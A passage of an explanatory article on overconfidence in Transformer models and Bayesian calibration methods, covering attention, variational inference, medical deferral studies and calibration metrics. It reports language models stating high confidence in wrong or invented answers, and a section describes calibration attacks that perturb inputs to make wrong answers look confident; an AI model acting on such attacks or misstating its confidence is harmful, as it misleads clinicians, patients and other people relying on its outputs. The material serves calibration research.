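# Overconfidence in Large Transformers and the Bayesian Methods for Calibrating Them

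## What a Transformer's confidence is, and what a Bayesian method changes

A Transformer is a neural network whose attention layers process each part of the input using information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it now underlies language models and many image classifiers. Given an input, a Transformer assigns a probability to every possible answer. Many Transformers are overconfident, meaning that their answers are right less often than these probabilities imply. The highest probability is therefore often a poor measure of how far to trust the answer, though people tend to use it as one.

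Bayesian methods are one family of remedies for overconfidence. An ordinary Transformer has one fixed value for each parameter, so it produces one set of probabilities for each input. A Bayesian method replaces some fixed quantity in the network with a probability distribution and averages the resulting predictions. The top answer usually stays the same, but its probability falls on inputs where different plausible values of that quantity lead to different answers. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that such methods could reduce language models' confident errors, and they identify scaling as the main obstacle.

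### From an input to a probability

The input reaches the network as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small patches of a picture. The network turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the base model of 2017, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. An attention layer then multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry to compare it with, and the value holds the content that the token can contribute. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the token vectors, then

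$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V,$$

and the output of the attention layer is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^\top$ holds one score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of its row, which gives positive shares that add to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

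The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the divisor, keys with 64 entries would produce scores with a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into a region where gradients are too small for training to work well.

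The shares are called attention weights. They are different from the network's trained parameters, such as the entries of $W_Q$, which are also called weights. The parameters stay the same after training, while the network computes new attention weights for every input.

A layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own three matrices and can capture a different kind of relation between tokens. The 2017 base model has eight heads with keys and values of length 64. It joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a further matrix $W^O$. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, and the layer adds the input of each stage back to its output. The 2017 model stacks six such layers to process the source sentence and six more to generate the translation. When generating the translation, it sets the attention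 scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so that each prediction depends only on the tokens before it.

After the last layer, a linear map converts the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for each class or each token in the vocabulary. A last softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The largest $p_k$ is the model's confidence. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the margin $m$, which is the first class's logit minus the second's. The first class has probability $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 4 gives 0.98.

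A trained Transformer is deterministic, so it computes the same probabilities each time it is given the same text. A chatbot can still answer the same question in different ways because the software draws each token at random from those probabilities. The probabilities do not indicate how well the training data constrained them.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Softmax guarantees that the final numbers are positive and add up to 1. It does not guarantee that they match how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state that further property formally. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

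$$\mathbb{P}\left(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The model is overconfident at that level if only 65 are correct, and underconfident if 90 are. Because confidence varies continuously, exact calibration can't be verified on a finite test set, so measures such as the expected calibration error group predictions of similar confidence.

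Calibration is a property of a set of predictions on a particular population of inputs. A single answer therefore can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, and a model that is calibrated on one hospital's scans may not be on another's. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where 70% of days are dry, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a dry day every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be dry.

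The definition above concerns only the top answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats this top-label calibration as a weaker but more practical version of a requirement that covers the probabilities of all possible answers. The difference matters when a decision also depends on the less likely answers. For example, a diagnostic model could be right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7 and still divide the other 0.3 badly between a harmless condition and a dangerous one.

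Overconfidence is common in modern networks but not universal, so anyone who relies on a model has to check its calibration. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. An old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that some newer families of networks were highly accurate and well calibrated.

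Language models can also state their confidence in words, which differs from the softmax probability. Papamarkou and colleagues gave two chat assistants the chemical formula of sulfuric acid and asked whether its name was osmium tetroxide. Both agreed, Bing Chat with a stated confidence of 100% and Llama 2 with 90%. The same definition of calibration applies to stated confidence, but a method that corrects the softmax probabilities does not necessarily correct it.

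### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A probability of one half can reflect either randomness or a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, and nothing comparable would settle the toss. Uncertainty that comes from randomness in the outcomes themselves, as with the coin, is called aleatoric. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means that it comes from limited data or knowledge and could be reduced with more data.

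The distinction matters most when a system can do something other than answer, such as pass a case to a doctor or ask for labels on the examples where more data would help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant if the system has to answer immediately.

A standard formula splits the two with the help of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Write $\theta$ for the network's parameters, and suppose that several settings of $\theta$ are plausible. As *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) sets it out,

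$$\underbrace{\mathbb{H}[y\mid x]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathbb{H}[y\mid x,\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{I}[y;\theta\mid x]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy that remains once the parameters are known. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is large when different parameter settings give different answers. For example, if two equally plausible settings both give heads a probability of 0.5, the total entropy is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one setting gives heads a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

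The split is less clean than the equation suggests. Which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what may change. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when each case has one measured feature but separate completely when a second is added. Mutual information also has faults as a measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites findings that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance and that existing estimators do little better than chance when the data are noisy. The paper favors splitting the variance of each class's probability instead. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, cites recent doubts that the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly in high-capacity models, where missing knowledge and random variation interact.

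This distinction matters for overconfidence because a network with one fixed setting of $\theta$ has no second term. Its probabilities can reflect noise in the data, but they do not account for other settings that would have fitted the training data about as well.

### Bayes' rule and the averaged prediction

Bayes' rule supplies that allowance. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the parameters before any data, and updates it with the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

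$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ measures how well a setting explains the data. The posterior, on the left, gives high density to settings that fit the data and were plausible to begin with. Ordinary training keeps only one setting. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out that training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, amounts to finding the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior.

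A Bayesian prediction uses the whole posterior. It averages the probabilities from every setting, each in proportion to its posterior density:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

The plausible settings agree where the data constrain the answer, so their average prediction is close to that of any single setting. They disagree where the data leave the answer open, which makes the average less extreme.

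Neither formula is computable for a large network, as Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, note of Transformers. The trouble in Bayes' rule is the denominator, known as the evidence:

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This integral has as many dimensions as the network has parameters. A grid with just two values per parameter would need $2^{1000}$ evaluations for a network of a thousand parameters, and language models have billions. The integral generally cannot be solved algebraically either, because the network is a deep stack of nonlinear layers. The averaged prediction has the same problem, because it is an integral over the posterior, which is itself intractable.

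### What averaging does to one prediction

The effect is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose the trained network gives a margin of 4 between the logits, and so a probability of 0.98, while the plausible parameter settings give margins with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. A margin one standard deviation above the mean, 7, gives a probability of 0.999, and one standard deviation below, 1, gives 0.73. The curve $\sigma$ is nearly flat at the top, so the higher margin raises the probability far less than the lower margin reduces it. The average of just these two probabilities is 0.87.

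For a Gaussian margin with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ there is a good approximation to the full average, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use in their analysis:

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

With $\mu=4$ and $v=9$ (a standard deviation of 3), the denominator is about 2.13, the softened margin is about 1.88, and the probability is again about 0.87. With the same $\mu$, a standard deviation of 1 gives a probability of 0.97, and a standard deviation of 10 gives 0.65.

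The denominator is always positive, so the softened margin keeps the sign of the original and the chosen class stays the same. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the decision boundary does not move under this approximation, so the correction does not reduce accuracy. With three or more classes, averaging can change which answer comes first.

A Bayesian prediction has to apply $\sigma$ before averaging, because averaging the margins first would give a margin of 4 and a probability of 0.98, the same as if there were no uncertainty. The method also differs from temperature scaling, a simple correction that divides the logits for every input by the same number, fitted on held-out data. The divisor in the Bayesian formula instead grows with $v$, which differs from input to input.

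A confidence of 0.87 is right if answers given that confidence are correct 87% of the time, and none of this guarantees that they are. A distribution that is too wide makes a model underconfident, and Kristiadi and colleagues warn that too broad a prior does this on inputs that resemble the training data. A test on held-out data is needed to show whether lowering the confidence improved calibration.

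### Variational inference

Computing the exact posterior is intractable, so practical methods approximate it. The most common method for Bayesian Transformers is variational inference (VI), which replaces the integral with an optimization problem. The designer picks a family of simple distributions $q(\theta)$ and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this closeness, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

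That divergence contains the unknown evidence, so no one can minimize it directly. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, give the standard way round. The log evidence splits into two parts,

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\big),$$

and the left side does not depend on $q$. Raising the first part must therefore lower the second by the same amount. The divergence is never negative, so the first part can never exceed the log evidence, hence its name, the evidence lower bound. Unlike the divergence from the posterior, it involves only quantities that a computer can estimate:

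$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term is the expected fit, which is high when parameters drawn from $q$ explain the training data well. On its own, it would shrink $q$ to a spike at the best-fitting parameters, which is ordinary training. The second term penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior, and would leave $q$ equal to the prior if it were the only term. The balance between the two determines the width of the fitted distribution, and therefore the size of the correction to the model's confidence.

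The usual family for neural networks is mean-field, in which the parameters are independent of one another. Blundell and colleagues give each weight a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of quantities to train. At each training step, the algorithm draws random noise $\epsilon$ and sets each weight to its mean plus its standard deviation times $\epsilon$. It then runs the network with those weights and adjusts the means and standard deviations by ordinary gradient descent.

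Independence is a strong assumption because weights in a network compensate for one another, so they are often correlated in the posterior. A mean-field distribution cannot represent these correlations. Blei and colleagues show that it also tends to understate the variance of each parameter, because the divergence heavily penalizes any $q$ that puts mass where the posterior has little. For example, if two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best mean-field fit gives each a standard deviation of only 0.44. The variance of their sum falls from 3.8 to 0.38, which makes predictions that depend on the sum overconfident. The variance of their difference rises from 0.2 to 0.38, so predictions that depend on the difference are underconfident.

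To predict, the method draws $S$ settings from the fitted distribution, runs the network once with each and averages the probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p\big(y\mid x,\theta^{(s)}\big), \qquad \theta^{(s)}\sim q(\theta).$$

Ten samples require ten passes through the network for one answer, unless the method can confine the randomness to a small part of the network. A deep ensemble takes the same average over settings from separate training runs. Papamarkou and colleagues report that ensembles often come closer to the exact Bayesian prediction than a single Gaussian does, because separate runs reach different peaks of the posterior, while a Gaussian covers only the area around one peak.

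### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) skips the parameters and puts a distribution on functions directly. Its defining property is that the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ sets the covariance between the values at two inputs, and usually gives similar inputs similar values. Suppose $\mathbf{y}$ holds observed values at training inputs $X$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, write the predictive mean and variance at new inputs $X_\star$ as

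$$\mathbf{m}_\star = K_{\star X}\,(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y},$$

$$\mathbf{S}_\star = K_{\star\star} - K_{\star X}\,(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,K_{X\star},$$

where each $K$ is a table of kernel values between the inputs in its subscripts. The mean is a weighted combination of the observed values. The variance starts at its prior level and falls by an amount that depends on how close the new inputs are to the training inputs. With one training point, a prior variance of 1 and noise variance of 0.1, a new input whose kernel value with that point is 0.9 has variance 0.26. An input unrelated to the training point has a kernel value of 0 and keeps the full variance of 1. This is the behavior that a fixed network lacks: uncertainty returns to its prior level away from the data. The drawback is the matrix inverse, whose cost grows with the cube of the number of training points, and sparse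 GPs reduce it by letting a small set of points stand in for the rest.

### Where the distribution can go

*Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao et al., 2024) sorts earlier work on Bayesian Transformers by which quantity is given a probability distribution. The literature has used three such quantities.

- In a weight-space method, the trained parameters are random, so each draw is a complete network that applies to every input.
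- In an attention-level method, the attention weights are random, so the share that each token gives to the others varies from draw to draw while the matrices behind the queries, keys and values stay fixed.
- In an output-level method, the result of a computation is random, whether or not any parameter or attention weight is.

In the last case, "output" can mean the output of an attention layer or of the whole network. An attention layer outputs vectors that later layers process. Mahfoozi and colleagues model these vectors as GP predictions, with the keys as training inputs, the values as noisy observations and the queries as new inputs. For the whole network, the distribution is over the logits, and only the final softmax follows.

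These categories overlap. A Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is a distribution over parameters, but because everything below that layer is fixed, it gives a Gaussian over the logits for any one input. Every method has to produce variation in the logits, since only that variation can change the final probability.

Cinquin and colleagues suspect that a reasonable-looking prior on a Transformer's weights can imply unreasonable beliefs about its answers, because the path from a distribution over parameters to a distribution over predictions is so complicated. This is their reason for moving the distribution nearer the output, where it is easier to interpret, although doing so means treating the parameters below it as known.

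## What overconfidence costs in medicine, driving and other safety-critical uses

Many systems use confidence to decide whether to act. A hospital might let a model clear scans by itself when its confidence is above some threshold and send the rest to a radiologist. A car usually can't wait for a person, so its fallback is a safe action such as slowing down. Researchers call this deferral or selective prediction. An overconfident model sends too few cases to the fallback and makes errors that a person could have caught.

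### Setting the threshold

The right threshold depends on the costs. Suppose that an error costs $C_E$, a human review costs $C_R$, and the reviewer is always right. If an answer is right with probability $p$, acting on it costs $(1-p)\,C_E$ on average. Acting alone is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_E < C_R, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > 1-\frac{C_R}{C_E}.$$

If an error is 50 times as bad as having a person review an answer, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 1 − 1/50 = 0.98. Suppose the model is overconfident, and its answers at 0.98 or above are right only 90% of the time. Accepting each of those answers without review then carries an expected loss equal to 0.1 × 50 = 5 reviews, five times the loss from sending it to a person.

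If the reviewer can also be wrong, with probability $h$, the expected cost of a review is $C_R + hC_E$ and the threshold drops to $1-h-C_R/C_E$. If the reviewer errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 0.93. The cost of an error, $C_E$, can also depend on its kind. A missed tumor usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a system may need a higher threshold for clearing a patient than for flagging one.

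The $p$ in the formula is the real frequency of correct answers, which the model's confidence only estimates. An operator who has measured the gap between the two on past cases can correct for it by rescaling the confidence. But stretching or compressing the scale leaves the cases in the same order, so if wrong answers come with confidence as high as right ones, no threshold separates them even after rescaling.

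Even a perfectly calibrated model refers every case if its confidence never reaches the threshold. If it decides cases alone at exactly 0.98 confidence, it still makes 20,000 errors in a million decisions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared two image classifiers under similar penalties for errors and referrals. The classifier with an error rate 8 percentage points lower had a calibration error 0.009 higher, but it incurred lower penalties at referral rates up to 70%. The same pattern held in the other model families tested, including Vision Transformers.

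### Medical questions and scans

On medical exam questions, strong language models have moderate calibration errors that vary by subject. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 88.6% correctly and had the lowest expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), at 0.06. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate, at 90.4%, but overconfident, with an error of 0.094. GPT-4o had the highest error, 0.127. Averaged over the models, the error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

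The paper is wrong to equate a calibration error of 0.10 with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right half the time has the same error, but none of its answers are highly confident. The study measured risk on exam questions and involved no patients.

Calibrating a model's confidence may not be enough to make deferring its uncertain answers useful. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found that two open-weight language models were strongly overconfident on exam questions. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, but deferral helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

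In a test on brain scans, confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open-weight vision-language models whether an image showed a tumor or other gross abnormality, and how confident they were. The 3,888 images were slices of scans from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 100 healthy volunteers. The most accurate model on the patients' slices, Qwen3.6-27B, was right on 66% of them, but its average confidence was about 0.95.

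The researchers then tried every possible threshold in hindsight. On the glioma patients, no threshold for any model selected a set of answers with an error rate of 5% or less. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and every other model could keep at most 2.5%.

Gemma-4-12B's averages over all the slices help explain this. Its mean confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumor and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. For "no tumor" answers, it was 0.905 whether the answer was right or wrong. The model's confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct. With an error limit of 20%, accepting every "tumor" answer kept 51.9% of the patients' slices, while the best confidence threshold kept 48.3%.

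This study was also a benchmark, and its labels came from outlines of annotated lesions, not from a radiologist's reading of each slice, so some of the scored errors may have been reasonable answers. The 5% result still held for four models retested on large lesions and on negative slices far from any lesion. The result applies to the confidence that models state in words, and probabilities taken from inside the network might work better.

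Deferral can backfire even when average calibration looks good. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays. One model, MeTra, combines the two sources with a Transformer and had an average calibration error of only 0.023. Before any deferral, it ranked a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it about 71% of the time. Among the patients it kept after deferral, that rate fell to 66%, averaged over a range of referral thresholds.

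The paper attributes the drop to overconfidence about rare conditions, but its evidence for that cause is weak. It measures calibration separately among patients who have a condition, so even a calibrated model that gives such a patient a 30% chance of having it shows a gap of 70 points. The drop could also come from referring the patients whose predictions are closest to 50%. For a rare condition, they include many of the patients who have it, so those left are mostly healthy, with a few cases that are hard to detect. Whichever explanation is right, the low average error did not guarantee useful deferral. The study used past records, so the results did not affect anyone's care.

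### How people respond to deferral and to confident errors

The cost formula treats the reviewer's error rate $h$ as fixed, but deferral may change it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians first worked without AI, then saw either all of a model's predictions or a version that replaced the wrong ones with a message that the model deferred to them. The table gives the results for the predictions that the second version hid. A false negative is a needed treatment the clinician did not give, and a false positive is an unneeded treatment the clinician gave.

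| What the clinician saw | Treatment accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought overtreatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy between deferral and no AI was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the deferral message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition.

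The researchers used the known diagnoses, not the model's confidence, to choose which predictions to hide. The experiment therefore tests how people react to deferral, regardless of the kind of network that produces the predictions. Real clinicians made worse decisions, but the experiment used only written cases, so it does not establish harm in deployment.

Patients are less able than clinicians to catch a confident error. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* evaluated language models that explain radiology to patients. The models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their most serious errors, ranging from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. The study did not measure how patients reacted.

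Overconfidence is also a problem in legal advice. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites tests in which leading models invented case citations and court decisions with complete confidence. It also cites research showing that people are likely to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident.

### Rare cases, new populations and patient groups

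A threshold that works on average can fail badly for a rare kind of case. Suppose a model answers 10,000 cases with a confidence of 0.99. For 9,900 of them the confidence is accurate, so the model makes 99 errors. The other 100 are unusual, and the model gets 50 of them wrong. Overall accuracy is 98.5%, only half a point below the confidence and still above the 0.98 threshold, but 1% of the cases produce a third of the errors. If preventing one error is worth 50 reviews, referring those 100 cases would take 100 reviews and prevent errors worth 2,500. All 10,000 cases have the same confidence, though, so it can't be used to find them.

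A change in population can affect every case. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues calculated how often Gemma-4-12B's "tumor" answers would be wrong if fewer slices contained a lesion but its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. In their sample, 70% of the patients' slices had a lesion, and 17% of the "tumor" answers were wrong. If only 10% of the slices had a lesion, 81% of those answers would be wrong.

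Testing on the wrong population can also make a poor model look safe. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% error limit on the healthy volunteers without deferring anything, because it seldom reported a tumor, but it missed 58% of the slices with a lesion when tested on the glioma patients.

Inputs can also lack the information needed to answer them. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested language models on 500 medical questions and found that some models stayed highly confident even when the correct answer was not available.

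Average calibration can hide errors for whole groups of patients, because overestimates for some cancel underestimates for others. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) gives an example from synthetic health data. The predictions had no detectable overall error but were too low for a third of the patient-years and too high elsewhere. Black patients were overrepresented in the underestimated third.

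Similar differences appear in language models. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.096 for the youngest patients and 0.173 for the oldest. In *Calibrated?* (2026), Testoni and Calixto tested nine language models on 2,364 medical questions and found that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion could distort both accuracy and calibration.

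A single threshold can produce different error rates between groups even when a model ranks patients equally well in each. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, most of them built on Vision Transformers, at two hospitals. At one hospital, 107 classifiers had significantly different false positive rates between racial groups, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median gap of 6. No classifier at either hospital ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another.

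Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model. But unequal false positive rates don't prove miscalibration, since a calibrated model also produces them when a condition is more common in one group than another.

### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can make a model's confidence misleading without changing any of its answers. This is possible because multiplying all the logits by the same number above 1 raises the top softmax probability without changing which class is on top, as Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87, and tripling them raises it to 0.95.

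An attacker who can't access the logits can alter the input instead. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) made small changes to images, keeping only those that moved the confidence in the desired direction without changing the predicted class. Their most damaging attack raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones. Against a Vision Transformer that classified German traffic signs, it raised the calibration error from 0.040 to 0.519 with an average of 137 queries per image, while accuracy stayed at 94.7%. A car that relied on such a classifier's confidence would tend to act on the signs it had misread and switch to its fallback for those it had read correctly.

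Another version of the attack only raises confidence, and ordinary monitoring could miss it. The traffic-sign model was slightly underconfident before the attack, so raising its average confidence from 0.922 to 0.976 reduced its calibration error to 0.029, even though wrong answers became more likely to pass a confidence threshold.

Averaging the outputs of a Vision Transformer and a convolutional network gave only partial protection. On CIFAR-100, an attack designed against the transformer raised the calibration error of the averaged output from 0.028 to 0.091. All of these tests used image datasets, and none involved a vehicle.

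### Official requirements

There is better evidence that regulators are interested in uncertainty than that they specifically require developers to report it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on calibrating medical vision-language models, says that regulators and professional bodies expect developers to describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral for each case. It cites the European Union's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ECRI, a patient-safety organization, but it is summarizing their expectations rather than quoting a rule. Boie and colleagues describe the AI Act more narrowly, as requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. That requirement alone does not oblige developers to publish calibrated probabilities.

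Developers of general-purpose language models rarely publish calibration results voluntarily. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The earlier GPT-4 report included some, which showed that post-training had worsened the model's calibration.

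## Measuring overconfidence and trying the simple corrections first

Developers rarely publish calibration results, so an organization that wants to rely on a model's confidence usually has to test it. The test needs labeled examples, the model's confidence on each one, and a record of which answers were right. The organization can use similar data to fit temperature scaling, a correction that takes almost no computation. A Bayesian method is worth the extra computation only if it does better than temperature scaling and two other simple corrections, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

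### From held-out data to a calibration error

The examples must be held out, which means the model did not train on them. A large network can classify almost every training example correctly, so its accuracy on those examples is a poor guide to its accuracy on new inputs. Fitting a correction requires a second held-out set, because a correction looks better than it is on the data used to fit it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* split the validation images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into 20% for fitting and 80% for measurement.

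The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. For each bin $B_m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of its predictions that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may involve only a few predictions.

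The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose that 1,000 predictions fall into three bins:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
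| 300 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.065. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.11. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But it is fragile because a nearly empty bin can determine it. If a bin holds only three predictions with a confidence of 0.55 and all three happen to be right, its gap is 0.45.

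Neither error shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models for satellite data, therefore also reports the average confidence minus the accuracy. In the example this is 0.903 − 0.838 = 0.065, which equals the ECE because all three bins are overconfident.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It uses the probability that the model gave to the correct answer $y_i$, whether or not that answer came first:

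$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

When a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, that answer adds 0.02 to the total negative log-likelihood (NLL). A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9, about as much as ten answers at 0.5. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that NLL can overemphasize such small probabilities.

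The Brier score is less sensitive to them. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction, which gives the correct class 1 and the others 0:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\big(p_k(x_i)-\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]\big)^2.$$

If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its Brier score is 0.14 when the first class is correct and 1.14 when the second is. The worst possible score is 2. Some papers divide the score by the number of classes, and others use only the model's confidence in its answer and whether that answer was right, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales.

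NLL and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. They also reward accuracy, so a good score does not prove good calibration. Ovadia and colleagues give a decomposition of the Brier score that separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}.$$

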